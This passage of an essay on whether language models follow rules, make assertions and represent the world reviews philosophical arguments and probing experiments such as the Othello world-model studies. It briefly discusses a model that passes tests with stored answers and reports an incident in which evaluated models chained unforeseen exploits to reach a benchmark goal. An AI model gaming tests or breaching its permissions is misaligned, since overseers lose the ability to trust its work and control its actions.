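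Janović and Babič turn to the philosopher Paul Horwich to decide between the last two. For Horwich, a word gets its meaning from a rough law about which sentences containing it speakers accept in which circumstances. For example, English speakers tend to accept "That's red" when they face a red surface. The law only describes what people do, and people ought to conform to it only because they will communicate better if they do. Janović and Babič find that a model's use of most words matches the community's almost perfectly, so by this standard the model seems to follow the rules implicitly. But then it is hard to say how the model differs from the bee. Horwich considered adding that a rule-follower must be able to correct its first inclination, though he doubted that this was necessary. Janović and Babič think a model would do badly on this condition, because it revises an answer only when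 somebody prompts it to.

That is out of date, because a model working on a program can now run the tests, read the error message and change its code before anyone has looked at it. Reasoning models also abandon a line of reasoning when they find a mistake in it, and training on tasks with checkable answers rewards them for doing so. Janović and Babič add that a chatbot has no sensors and no means of acting, but a model with a camera has a sensor, and a model with tools can act.

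A better objection is that a reward isn't a rule. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests contain three lists. A program that recognises those three and returns stored answers will pass every test, so training will strengthen whatever produced it. The tests don't distinguish this program from one that sorts, just as your past sums didn't distinguish plus from quus. The programmer, applying their own standard, would say that the program with stored answers doesn't sort.

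But a pupil who memorises the answers to an old exam has done the same thing, and we don't conclude that pupils can't follow rules. We would set the pupil a new problem, and we can likewise give the program a fourth list and check whether the model's answer includes a warning that the tests were too weak. We can also "correct" the model when it was right. A model that gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones is following the user rather than the rule. A model that defends the right answer, accepts a justified correction and applies it to later cases the user never mentioned is doing most of what a teacher looks for.

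However, correcting a model in conversation doesn't change its parameters, so the next user may see the same mistake unless the developers retrain the model or the system keeps notes. If a man with severe amnesia learned a card game in the morning and forgot it by the evening, we would still say that he followed its rules at lunchtime. Similarly, losing a correction limits how long a model can hold itself to a rule, but doesn't show that it never does.

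### Accountability

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote. Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist, offers a general theory of who answers for a model's words in *Asymmetric Communication*. He calls the exchange between a person and a model asymmetric because it meets three conditions:

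- Only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness on it.
- Only people bear commitments and answer for the consequences.
- An output has standing in a conversation only if people take it up. An answer that nobody reads is no move at all, and an answer that a user rejects owes what standing it has to the rejection.

Fenoglio holds that these conditions don't depend on how capable the model is, though a better model makes them easier to forget. Training on human feedback doesn't change them either, in his view, because it uses people's assessments as a training signal but doesn't make the model an assessor. When two models exchange messages, the exchange means nothing until a person reads the result or acts on it. He says the same about models that work for long periods on their own. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models under evaluation chained together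 exploits that nobody had foreseen to reach a benchmark goal. People had set the goal and the permissions, and people detected the breach and answered for it. He concludes that people remained accountable even though the models had been outside human control for a time.

Fenoglio argues that nothing a model did would be enough for it to count as making a commitment, because "the criterion is not behavioral but positional." A speaker must have a place in a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences of losing its entitlement. He leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in that position, but on his account no test of the machine's abilities could show that it was already there.

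Although this looks like a way of protecting the thesis from evidence, many ordinary facts also depend on a person's or thing's position within institutions. We have to look at those institutions to find out whether a banknote is legal tender or a woman is a judge, because examining the paper or testing her knowledge of the law won't tell us. We can test Fenoglio's second condition in the same way, by checking who pays when a chatbot misleads someone. If a legislature allowed people to sue an AI system that held its own assets, as they can sue a company, the answer would begin to change.

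The other two conditions are harder to test. Suppose one model reviews another's code and rejects it with reasons, and the second model fixes the fault, without any person reading the exchange. This seems to be a counterexample to the first condition. Fenoglio would say that people set up the review, and that it has no standing until somebody takes up the result. No observation could count against this reply, because the third condition now serves as a definition of "standing".

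The definition is also questionable. Brandom's account requires speakers to assess one another, but it isn't obvious why the assessors must be human. Fenoglio appeals to Kripke's version of the rule-following argument, on which no fact about an isolated system settles what it means. Readers of Wittgenstein dispute that version, and a model that exchanges messages with people and other programs isn't isolated. Position also can't be all there is to meaning something. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South refused to let enslaved people testify against whites. This denied them a position, but they still knew what they would have said. Fenoglio could answer that they held one another to account outside the courtroom. They did, but we can observe what speakers do among themselves, and he has ruled out observing it in machines.

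Fenoglio is right about who is currently accountable for a chatbot's words, and his point is useful in law. But it doesn't follow that the chatbot knows or understands nothing. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, Marie O'Connor also concludes that behaviour alone can't settle whether AI systems are fellow participants in our language-games.

According to Fenoglio, Emanuele Bottazzi Grifoni and Roberta Ferrario argue in their 2025 paper that models lack constancy, meaning that a model loses track of what a conversation is about when somebody denies, contradicts or changes something. They conclude that talking to a model gives only an illusion of communication. Fenoglio accepts that models lack constancy but thinks people can supply it for both sides. One could test the claim by telling a model that the brass key opens the cellar, changing the story twice, and asking about "the other key"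 fifty messages later. If a model kept track as well as people do, Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario's argument would fail for that model.

### What we owe a chatbot

An airport employee who announces a delay over the loudspeaker makes an assertion. Some philosophers ask why the same announcement from a computer shouldn't be one too, since passengers learn the same thing from it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that they learn it in a different way. In a cooperative conversation, we rely on the speaker to give proper weight to what we want to find out and to speak accordingly, a disposition Almotahari calls discursive respect.

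Respect of this kind has to be mutual, because someone who benefits from a partner's cooperation and gives none back is freeloading. If Ann walks off in the middle of your sentence, she owes you an apology or an explanation. But if you close the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering, you owe it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some in return. It therefore can't cooperate in the relevant sense, so it can't make assertions.

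Almotahari then extends the argument from assertion to meaning, using a comparison from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone who could sort chess positions into won and lost, but had no idea that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, to understand what it is for a sentence to be true, one has to know how to aim at truth when making assertions. If models can't aim at truth out of respect for a listener, Almotahari doubts that they understand truth, and asks how they could then know what English sentences mean. Almotahari presents this as a challenge, not a proof. If it succeeds, it also counts against Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that models might borrow the reference of names by belonging to our linguistic community.

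Closing the browser tab is weak evidence, though. Discursive respect means giving weight to someone's goal in a conversation. If the chatbot's only goal is to help you, and you leave because you have what you need, you haven't thwarted that goal. Almotahari thinks that we owe respect only to something we can harm, for instance by making it feel small. But whether a system takes account of your goals is a separate question from whether you can hurt it. Almotahari already allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return. A model might be the reverse case, taking account of your goals without your owing it anything.

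Almotahari also points to the false statements that models make, and to the fact that training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. That describes the first stage of training, but rewards for checkable answers do depend on correctness, although they cover only some of what people ask. The point about giving one's word still stands. Ann's promise is worth something partly because she has a reputation to lose, and a chatbot that writes "I promise" has nothing comparable at stake in the conversation.

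### A shared life

Wittgenstein writes in Part II of the *Investigations* that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him." We understand what people say because we know what people need, fear and find funny. Beran, in *Alone Together*, applies a related thought to conversations about music. Two friends who describe what a piece does to them can't be sure that they mean the same thing. They bridge this gap by trusting each other and making an effort to reach out. A conversation with ChatGPT doesn't rest on such trust, so the gap remains. Beran is commenting on our current concepts and makes no prediction about future chatbots.

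A transcript of such a conversation would leave out much of what made it work. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object to the assumption that a natural language is a complete thing that a model could capture. But a model in daily use doesn't only learn from transcripts. It also takes part in many conversations, some of which last for months with the help of saved notes. People trust it enough to ask for comfort as well as facts, though this doesn't show that their trust is justified.

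Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, accepts that models are language users in Wittgenstein's sense, at least in the "digital language-games" that people play through chat windows. But Mollema resists concluding that a model is in love or in pain. People draw that conclusion because, until now, they have met fluent speech only in living speakers. Mollema argues that such words would apply only to a system that maintained itself as an organism does and could die.

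Mollema also writes that any meaningful use of language presupposes this kind of self-maintenance. That is hard to reconcile with calling models language users, unless there are two grades of use, and Mollema does say that chatbots aren't "full-blown" language users. The requirement is also more convincing for some words than for others. It is easy to see why only something that must feed itself can be hungry, but much less clear why knowing the capital of France would require self-maintenance.

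*Asymmetric Communication* summarises the work of Fintan Mallory, who uses Wittgenstein's rejection of inner meanings to explain how a model can talk coherently without human-like understanding. The same rejection is a problem for the many critics who say a model merely imitates people because it lacks an inner process of understanding. They can't make that objection if no such process underlies what people say.

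One argument that a machine could share the human form of life starts from an imagined history in which robots have always lived among human beings, in roughly equal numbers. They eat, sleep, grow up and grow old, and differ from humans only in having silicon instead of a brain. For thousands of years nobody looks inside a head. Words like "think" and "pain" develop in this mixed society, and people apply them to everybody. If someone then discovered the difference, neither group would have a good reason to decide that the other had never really thought or suffered, because the words developed to describe what they all had in common.

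Our words for the mind developed before anyone knew much about brains, so they can't have required a brain from the start. Wittgenstein suggests trying to tell yourself, in the street, that the children over there are mere automata (§420). He expects the words to become empty or give you an uncanny feeling.

Discovering what something is made of sometimes changes how we apply a word. People who mistook iron pyrites for gold said, on learning its composition, that it had never been gold. But when chemists found that "jade" covered two different minerals, people went on calling both jade. The discovery in the story might show that the robots never thought if "think" works like "gold", but if it works like "jade", they think as much as anyone does. Wittgenstein's view that the criteria for such words lie in behaviour and circumstances favours the comparison with jade. This seems right for "think"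 and "know", but it is harder to be confident about "pain".

Even if the argument works, it doesn't extend to chatbots. The robots in the story share everything that people do, including puberty and old age, whereas a chatbot shares only conversation and some kinds of work. The story removes one reason for saying that machines could never take part in human life, but how much of that life a word requires would still have to be settled for each word. Martin Stokhof, whom Mollema quotes, thinks the matter will depend on upbringing, and expects people who grow up with AI much as they grow up with one another to take the same attitude to both.

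### Conventions among machines

If machines need a community to follow rules, perhaps they could form their own. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested something close to this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Agents run by language models interacted in pairs, and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. No agent could see the whole group's choices, yet the groups settled on shared names. Some groups also favoured particular names even though agents tested alone showed no such preference.

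A simplified example shows how a group can do this without a leader. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and 60% of a large group currently pick A. Each agent remembers its last five partners and picks whichever name most of them used. The chance that at least three of five partners used A is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so in the next round about 68% pick A. Repeating the calculation gives 81% and then 95%. A small lead grows until nearly everyone uses the same name. If B had happened to be ahead at the start, B would have won.

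The agents in this example only copy the majority, so a convention can arise where nobody follows a rule. A norm requires more than copying. If picking B were a *mistake* in the group, others would object, and the agent that picked B would treat the objection as a reason to change. In the experiment, a mismatch was bad because the researchers penalized it. Fenoglio concludes that such conventions are only stable patterns, which become norms when people take them up.

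An experiment could look for the missing part by letting agents give up some of their own points to penalise another agent for using the wrong name with a third. If they did so, and the offender then apologised or appealed to an exception that the others accepted, the group would be doing something much more like scorekeeping. The researchers would have to avoid suggesting this behaviour in the instructions, and allow for the fact that the models learned from text in which people often scold each other. A sceptic could still say that the agents were acting out human norms, but human children also pick up most of their norms from others.

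### New words in science

The sociologist of science Harry Collins thinks that communities matter for discovery as well as for meaning. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that English is located in the society that speaks it, not in anybody's brain, and that the same is true of the specialised language of a science. He accepts that machines can discover things people can't in what he calls closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules fixed. He includes chess, protein folding and mathematical problems, so the recent AI proofs don't refute him. But at the frontier, scientists have yet to agree on what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON "rediscovered" Kepler's laws, but its programmers had given it figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what to look for. Collins thinks a group of researchers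 does this by inventing language for problems nobody foresaw, and that an outsider to the group can't.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how such a group works. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that rejected the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but they all decided not to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and it looked like one more attack on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another, and Collins and Thorne argue that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to that talk.

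The difference between "cannot" and "do not" matters a great deal here, because a laboratory could let a model read its messages and listen to its meetings. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as part of the conversation once people know each other. A model with a search tool could also check an author's record and who cites the journal. To test the claim, researchers could give one copy of a model a year of a group's messages and recordings, and another copy only the published papers. Both copies would then sort new papers into those worth following up and those to ignore, as would specialists who had not seen the copies' choices. If the first copy agreed with the specialists much more often than the second, Collins would be right that talk matters but wrong to say "cannot".

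Collins and Thorne also need a way to tell reasoning from borrowed discussion. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall problem, the puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. Later models succeeded. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having written about the silly version in the meantime, or to developers having patched the models by hand. They invented a new version, which models and people answered very differently, and they expect the models to catch up in the same way. Someone could test this explanation by keeping a set of such puzzles secret. If later models solved them, borrowed discussion of those puzzles couldn't be the reason.

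The claim about new language is the hardest to make precise. A model can easily coin a word, so inventing language must mean introducing a distinction that a research community finds it needs. *The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) proposes a playful contest in which machines and people apply and stretch the categories that people use. That might reveal some of the skill, but a player could impress the others without changing how a field works. A stricter test would mix terms proposed by models and by scientists, hide their origins, and check which ones specialists were still using in their own papers three years later.

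Collins might reply that it was the specialists who invented the terms, by adopting them. He would then be in Fenoglio's position, and no success by a model could count against his view. But that standard would also mean that no individual scientist has ever invented a term.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that models can't make the leap from a surprising result to a new explanation. It traces Einstein's ability to make that leap to thought experiments that tied symbols to physical sensation. Collins's doubts about such discoveries rest instead on models' lack of a community. The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If Collins is right, a model that takes part in a laboratory's conversations for a year should get better at frontier science even without a body, and a robot that never talks to scientists should not.

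## Experiments on internal representations: does a model picture a world?

Collins's argument is about communities, so nobody could settle it by looking inside a model. A system passes the structural test, by contrast, if its inner state pictures a situation part by part and the system uses those parts separately. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, which nobody can do with a brain, but the record is thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token. They need experiments to find out whether any of those numbers represent anything.

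### Othello without a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello, a world so small that nobody disputes what its parts are. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a given square may change colour many times during a game.

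Li and colleagues trained a small network, similar to GPT-2, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens, such as C4 and H6, and learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in the tokens marked C4 as a neighbour of B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memory can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that begins with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of just 0.02% on the full range of games.

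To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes. They ran the network on many games, saved its activations after each move, and used an ordinary program to work out the true board at that point. Each probe learned to predict from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, while the network stayed unchanged. Finally, they tested the probes on positions the probes had not been trained on.

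A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there were three activations, with the values 2, −1 and 3. If the probe's weights for "black" are 1, 0 and 1, the total for "black" is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. If the weights for "white" are 0, 2 and −1, the total for "white" is 0 − 2 − 3 = −5, so the probe predicts "black". The Othello network has 512 activations at each layer, and the probe has a weight for each.

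Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, while probes with an extra layer of computation got as low as 1.7%. On a network with random parameters, these more complex probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, so training the network had made a difference.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. The list of moves contains the same information, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from it. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe may have done some of that computation itself.

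Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% for black and white. The model had represented the board all along, but by whose disc was on each square instead of by colour. Linear probes for colour probably did worse because a black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, and no weighted sum can reverse its answer from one move to the next.

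### Changing the board

A system can contain information that it doesn't use. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change its activations and observe the effect on its output.

Suppose C2 is mine, D2 is yours and E2 is empty. I can play on E2, because that traps the disc on D2. If D2 were mine, E2 would no longer be a legal move, unless it trapped discs in some other direction. So if the network relies on its internal state for D2, changing that state from "yours" to "mine" should remove E2 from its predictions, even though the list of moves in its input is the same.

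Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind and counted errors against the edited board, meaning legal moves the network missed and illegal moves it predicted. They found an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 just by adding the probe's weights for the desired state to the activations. The network therefore uses this information about the board when it predicts moves.

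### Squares, discs and their combinations

A direction, meaning a particular weighting of all 512 activations, stands for "D2 is mine", and no single activation stands for D2. There are 192 such directions, three for each square. They could still be a mere list of labels, like the file that stored "The kitchen light is on" as item 1. A picture needs parts that recur, so that the same "mine" can go with D2 or with E2.

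Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such parts. Their probe has one list of numbers for each square and one for each state of a square, and it combines them by multiplication. In a board with two squares, let (1, 0) stand for the first square and (0, 1) for the second, and let (1, 0) also stand for "mine" and (0, 1) for "yours". Multiply each number for a square by each number for its state, and add up the resulting tables:

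| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First square mine, second yours | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First square yours, second mine | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each cell lists that column from top to bottom. Both boards have the same four parts and differ only in how those parts are paired, as do "Ann sits left of Bob" and "Bob sits left of Ann".

A probe of this form recovered the real board with 99% accuracy, using 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. With 64 numbers per square, such a probe could reproduce any set of linear probes, whatever the network was like, so only the reduction from 64 to 52 is evidence of shared structure. The lists for the squares also fall into an order that follows the rows and columns of the board. The interventions are more convincing, because when Lee and colleagues changed the states of several squares at once, the network's predictions matched the new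 board almost perfectly.

In their probe, one dimension separates empty squares from full ones and another separates "mine" from "yours", so a square can't be both mine and yours. Each square therefore works like the dial for a point with ten possible colours, and the board works like the panel of bulbs with a dial in place of each bulb. The four central squares are never empty, so there are 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 7 × 10²⁹, ways to fill the board, but legal play can't reach all of them. Li and colleagues made another 1,000 edits that produced unreachable boards, and the average error was only 0.06. So the parts of the state can be combined in ways that the discs can't be in a legal game.

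This matches the *Tractatus* about as closely as one could hope for in a machine, but the match has gaps. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. The network must therefore have a shortcut that bypasses the board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves when few are left. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames, so it seems to use both methods.

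The structure also does not determine which square is which. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, and a random game is as likely as its rotated version. The network therefore could not learn from its training data whether A1 is one corner or the opposite one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the convention that links each token to a square among the "bridge principles" of the case. The feelers make this link in the *Tractatus*, and here people make it when they write down their games.

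Lavelle objected that a list of Othello moves fixes a single position, but it does so only given the rules, which the network had to learn. *MetaOthello* (2026) illustrates this by training on several versions of the game, in which the same moves lead to different boards. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested how well the original network follows the rules. Its chance of generating an illegal move rises during the game but reaches only about 7% by move 58. When a game contains an illegal move, the activations tend to change by an unusual amount. A score based on this ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues show only a correlation, and an unusual change in the activations doesn't by itself mean that the network rejects the move as illegal.

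### Maps of places and dates

With full-size language models, researchers can compare activations with the locations of real places instead of with a board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran nearly 40,000 place names from around the world through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict dates, using the names of historical figures, news headlines, and the titles of songs, films and books.

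They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places in the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a more flexible probe to the same data and traced curved paths and surfaces for time and space in the smallest Llama-2 model.

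A probe could score well on places even if the model has no map. If the model's activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn a position for each country and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. The largest model's average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where chance is 0.5. The probe tended to put places in a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial features, and they admit that a hierarchy of regions might produce the same result.

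The names themselves also give something away. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a program that only looked up "Iowa" would put that county in roughly the right place. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes that researchers report a probe's score relative to a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input:

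(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 0.9, a score of 0.6 recovers two thirds of what there was to find when the floor is 0, but only a quarter when the floor is 0.5. Garg rechecked four influential findings, including those on geography and Othello, against a floor computed from the input text. Some held up, but the text largely explained others.

The evidence that Llama-2 uses these states is weaker than the evidence for the Othello model. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model that tracks release dates. When they set this unit to different values as the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed.

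The published maps also combine thousands of separate runs, one for each name. While the model processes "Lima", it need not represent Paris at all. Gurnee and Tegmark found something more like a card index, with coordinates on each card, than a map. The coordinates fix the distance between any two places, but finding that distance requires a further step of comparing them.

### Good predictions from a bad map

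Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubt that a model's accurate predictions show much about how it produces them. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the game, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

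For a more realistic case, they took the starting points and destinations of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained networks to predict the next direction, such as north or east. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from slightly varied ones, and some from random ones. Two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination leave a driver with the same options, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both.

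| Training routes | Next direction is legal | Probe finds the current corner | Same continuations after different routes | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Varied shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The fourth column is a score from 0 to 1. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the third network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. True routes with the same rate of random errors gave a much better map.

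The probe results call for caution, because a probe for the current corner succeeded even in networks that failed almost as soon as they had to leave their usual routes. Each network contained information about its location, but its next move also depended on the route it had taken to get there.

On the same tests, an Othello network trained on random games passed, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Championship games and shortest taxi routes both leave most of the possibilities unexplored. There were also more random games than championship games, but quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the set of varied shortest routes was ten times as large as the set of plain ones and produced no better map.

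Vafa, Chen and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about which clues could be added, and it scored 0.21 on this test. GPT-4 is now old, and the result may not hold for current models.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on the gravitational forces. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One formula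 was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on the distance.

The network did not need forces to predict orbits, though. Kepler did it with ellipses decades before Newton, and he had a model of the solar system, if not the deepest one. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that small design changes determine which model a network learns. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training. It fitted ellipses when it could use a long stretch of past positions, but came to represent Newton's forces when they restricted it to the most recent ones.

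In the 2025 study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues also returned to Othello, training networks further to output the whole board. The networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right next moves. The researchers concluded that the networks recover "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This suggests that such a network may not rely on the board when it learns something else. The result is compatible with the interventions, which show that the original network uses a board for the task it learned.

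### Having a map and using it

A model may also build a map and fail to use it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed fruits on a grid and gave language models the sequence of fruits visited on a random walk. After seeing a few example pairs, the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. Lepori and colleagues had already found that models do badly at this even when their activations reflect the grid.

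Matsutani and colleagues added complete worked examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, and accuracy rose in all nine models they tried. In the models they examined internally, a probe could recover the grid equally well with or without the examples, but erasing the grid information did more damage when the examples were there. So the examples led the models to make more use of a map that was already present.

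Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, draws a related distinction between using a map and making one. In Wu's example, two systems have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they agree on every question about that map. When both are given reports about the connections in a different town, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. We could not have predicted which would do so from any test on the original map. Wu concludes that the Othello board supports claims about what the network can do with Othello, but not the claim that it could work out an unfamiliar game. The fruit experiment provides some evidence of mapmaking, since each grid was new to the model.

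### One state for several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced the features involved, meaning patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others, specific to each language, helped determine the language of the answer. If the limits of a model's world were those of some particular language, we would instead expect the model to have separate states for "small" in English and "petit" in French.

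They confirmed this by replacing features inside the model. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", the model gave a word similar to "small" in each language, and when they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", it gave the word for "cold". The languages didn't share all their features, and English had some special status. But the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

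This counts against the popular reading of 5.6, that a speaker's vocabulary limits the speaker's world. The model can use what it learned about smallness from French texts when it answers in Chinese. But this doesn't show that the model can represent anything that no human language expresses, since all three languages have a word for "small".

This finding doesn't affect the logical reading, because the limit it describes is that of any possible language. On that reading, English and French have always had the same limit, and a state that serves both lies inside it, as the words do. Finding three entirely separate sets of features wouldn't have refuted the logical reading either.

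### Pictures and mere correlates

Researchers often call internal states like the Othello board representation a "world model", but they don't all mean the same thing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", meaning one that preserves structure. That is close to the picture theory. *MetaOthello*'s working definition requires only that an internal state be sufficient to reconstruct the hidden situation. The dial with eight positions would qualify, even if the system never used any part of it to stand for the hall light.

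Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables reliable behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Someone who could only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, for example, couldn't exploit its information about the streets. The Othello board meets these conditions well. The fruit grid carries information even without worked examples, but has less effect on the answer. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes do less well on reliability, because a few detours make them fail.

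In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed the further condition that the state must be able to misrepresent. Yetman rejects it, partly because the accuracy of a representation doesn't always determine whether someone using it succeeds. A driver who keeps to the highways does fine with a map that gets only the highways right, and someone who holds a perfect map upside down gets lost. These cases show that misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure. But the highway map is wrong about the side streets, so the example assumes that misrepresentation is possible. Harding's condition seems right for anything we would call a picture, since a false seating plan still pictures a seating arrangement.

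Correlation alone can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. A smoke alarm goes off when there is a fire and also when somebody burns toast. If it represented whatever sets it off, it would represent "fire or burnt toast" and could never give a false alarm. We call it a false alarm when toast sets it off because people install smoke alarms to detect fires. Nobody designed the Othello network's state for D2, but training might play a similar role. On the theories Wu calls teleosemantic, what a state represents may depend on what it was selected for.

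It is then hard to say exactly what training selected. Training rewarded predicting the next move, so one could argue that the network's state stands for a set of legal moves, not a board. On that view, a state that encodes the wrong board but allows the right moves contains no mistake. The best reply is that the state has parts that match the squares one by one, and changing one part changes the moves the network predicts just as changing the disc on that square would change the legal moves. A description that mentioned only sets of moves would not explain this.

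One of Li and colleagues' examples also bears on misrepresentation. They edited the state of C4 at a single layer, and by the next layer it had reverted. It stayed changed only when they repeated the edit at later layers. The activations for the earlier moves were still intact, and the network had used them again. The edited state conflicted with something else in the system, and the system restored the correct one, though it would be too much to say that the network noticed a mistake. The network can compare its board only with the list of moves, whereas a host can check a seating plan against the table.

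## Experiments on the gap between what models know and what they say

The Othello network has a token for each square but none for "black", "mine" or "yours", so it cannot state whose disc is on D2. By the verbal test, it therefore represents no discs at all. Yet changing its internal state for D2 changes the moves it predicts, which makes the network a counterexample to the test. Its predictions do not count as a description of the board, because different boards can allow the same moves.

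A gap between knowing and saying is harder to show in chatbots, because they have words for almost everything people write about. A chatbot would have to contain information that it has the words for but doesn't give when asked. It also matters when a chatbot states something it doesn't know, since people who judge a model by its answers tend to assume that it knows whatever it states fluently.

### The answer that never comes

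In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, and sampled 1,000 answers. "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, was by far the most likely answer. "Volvo" came up occasionally, and "Volvo Buses", the answer in their dataset, never did.

They don't judge what a model knows by a single answer. They collect plausible answers, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

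K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

The two correct answers and four incorrect ones here form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The scores can come from the probability that the model produces the answer, the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or a linear probe on its activations.

| Answer | Producing it | Replying "True" | Probe |
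|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
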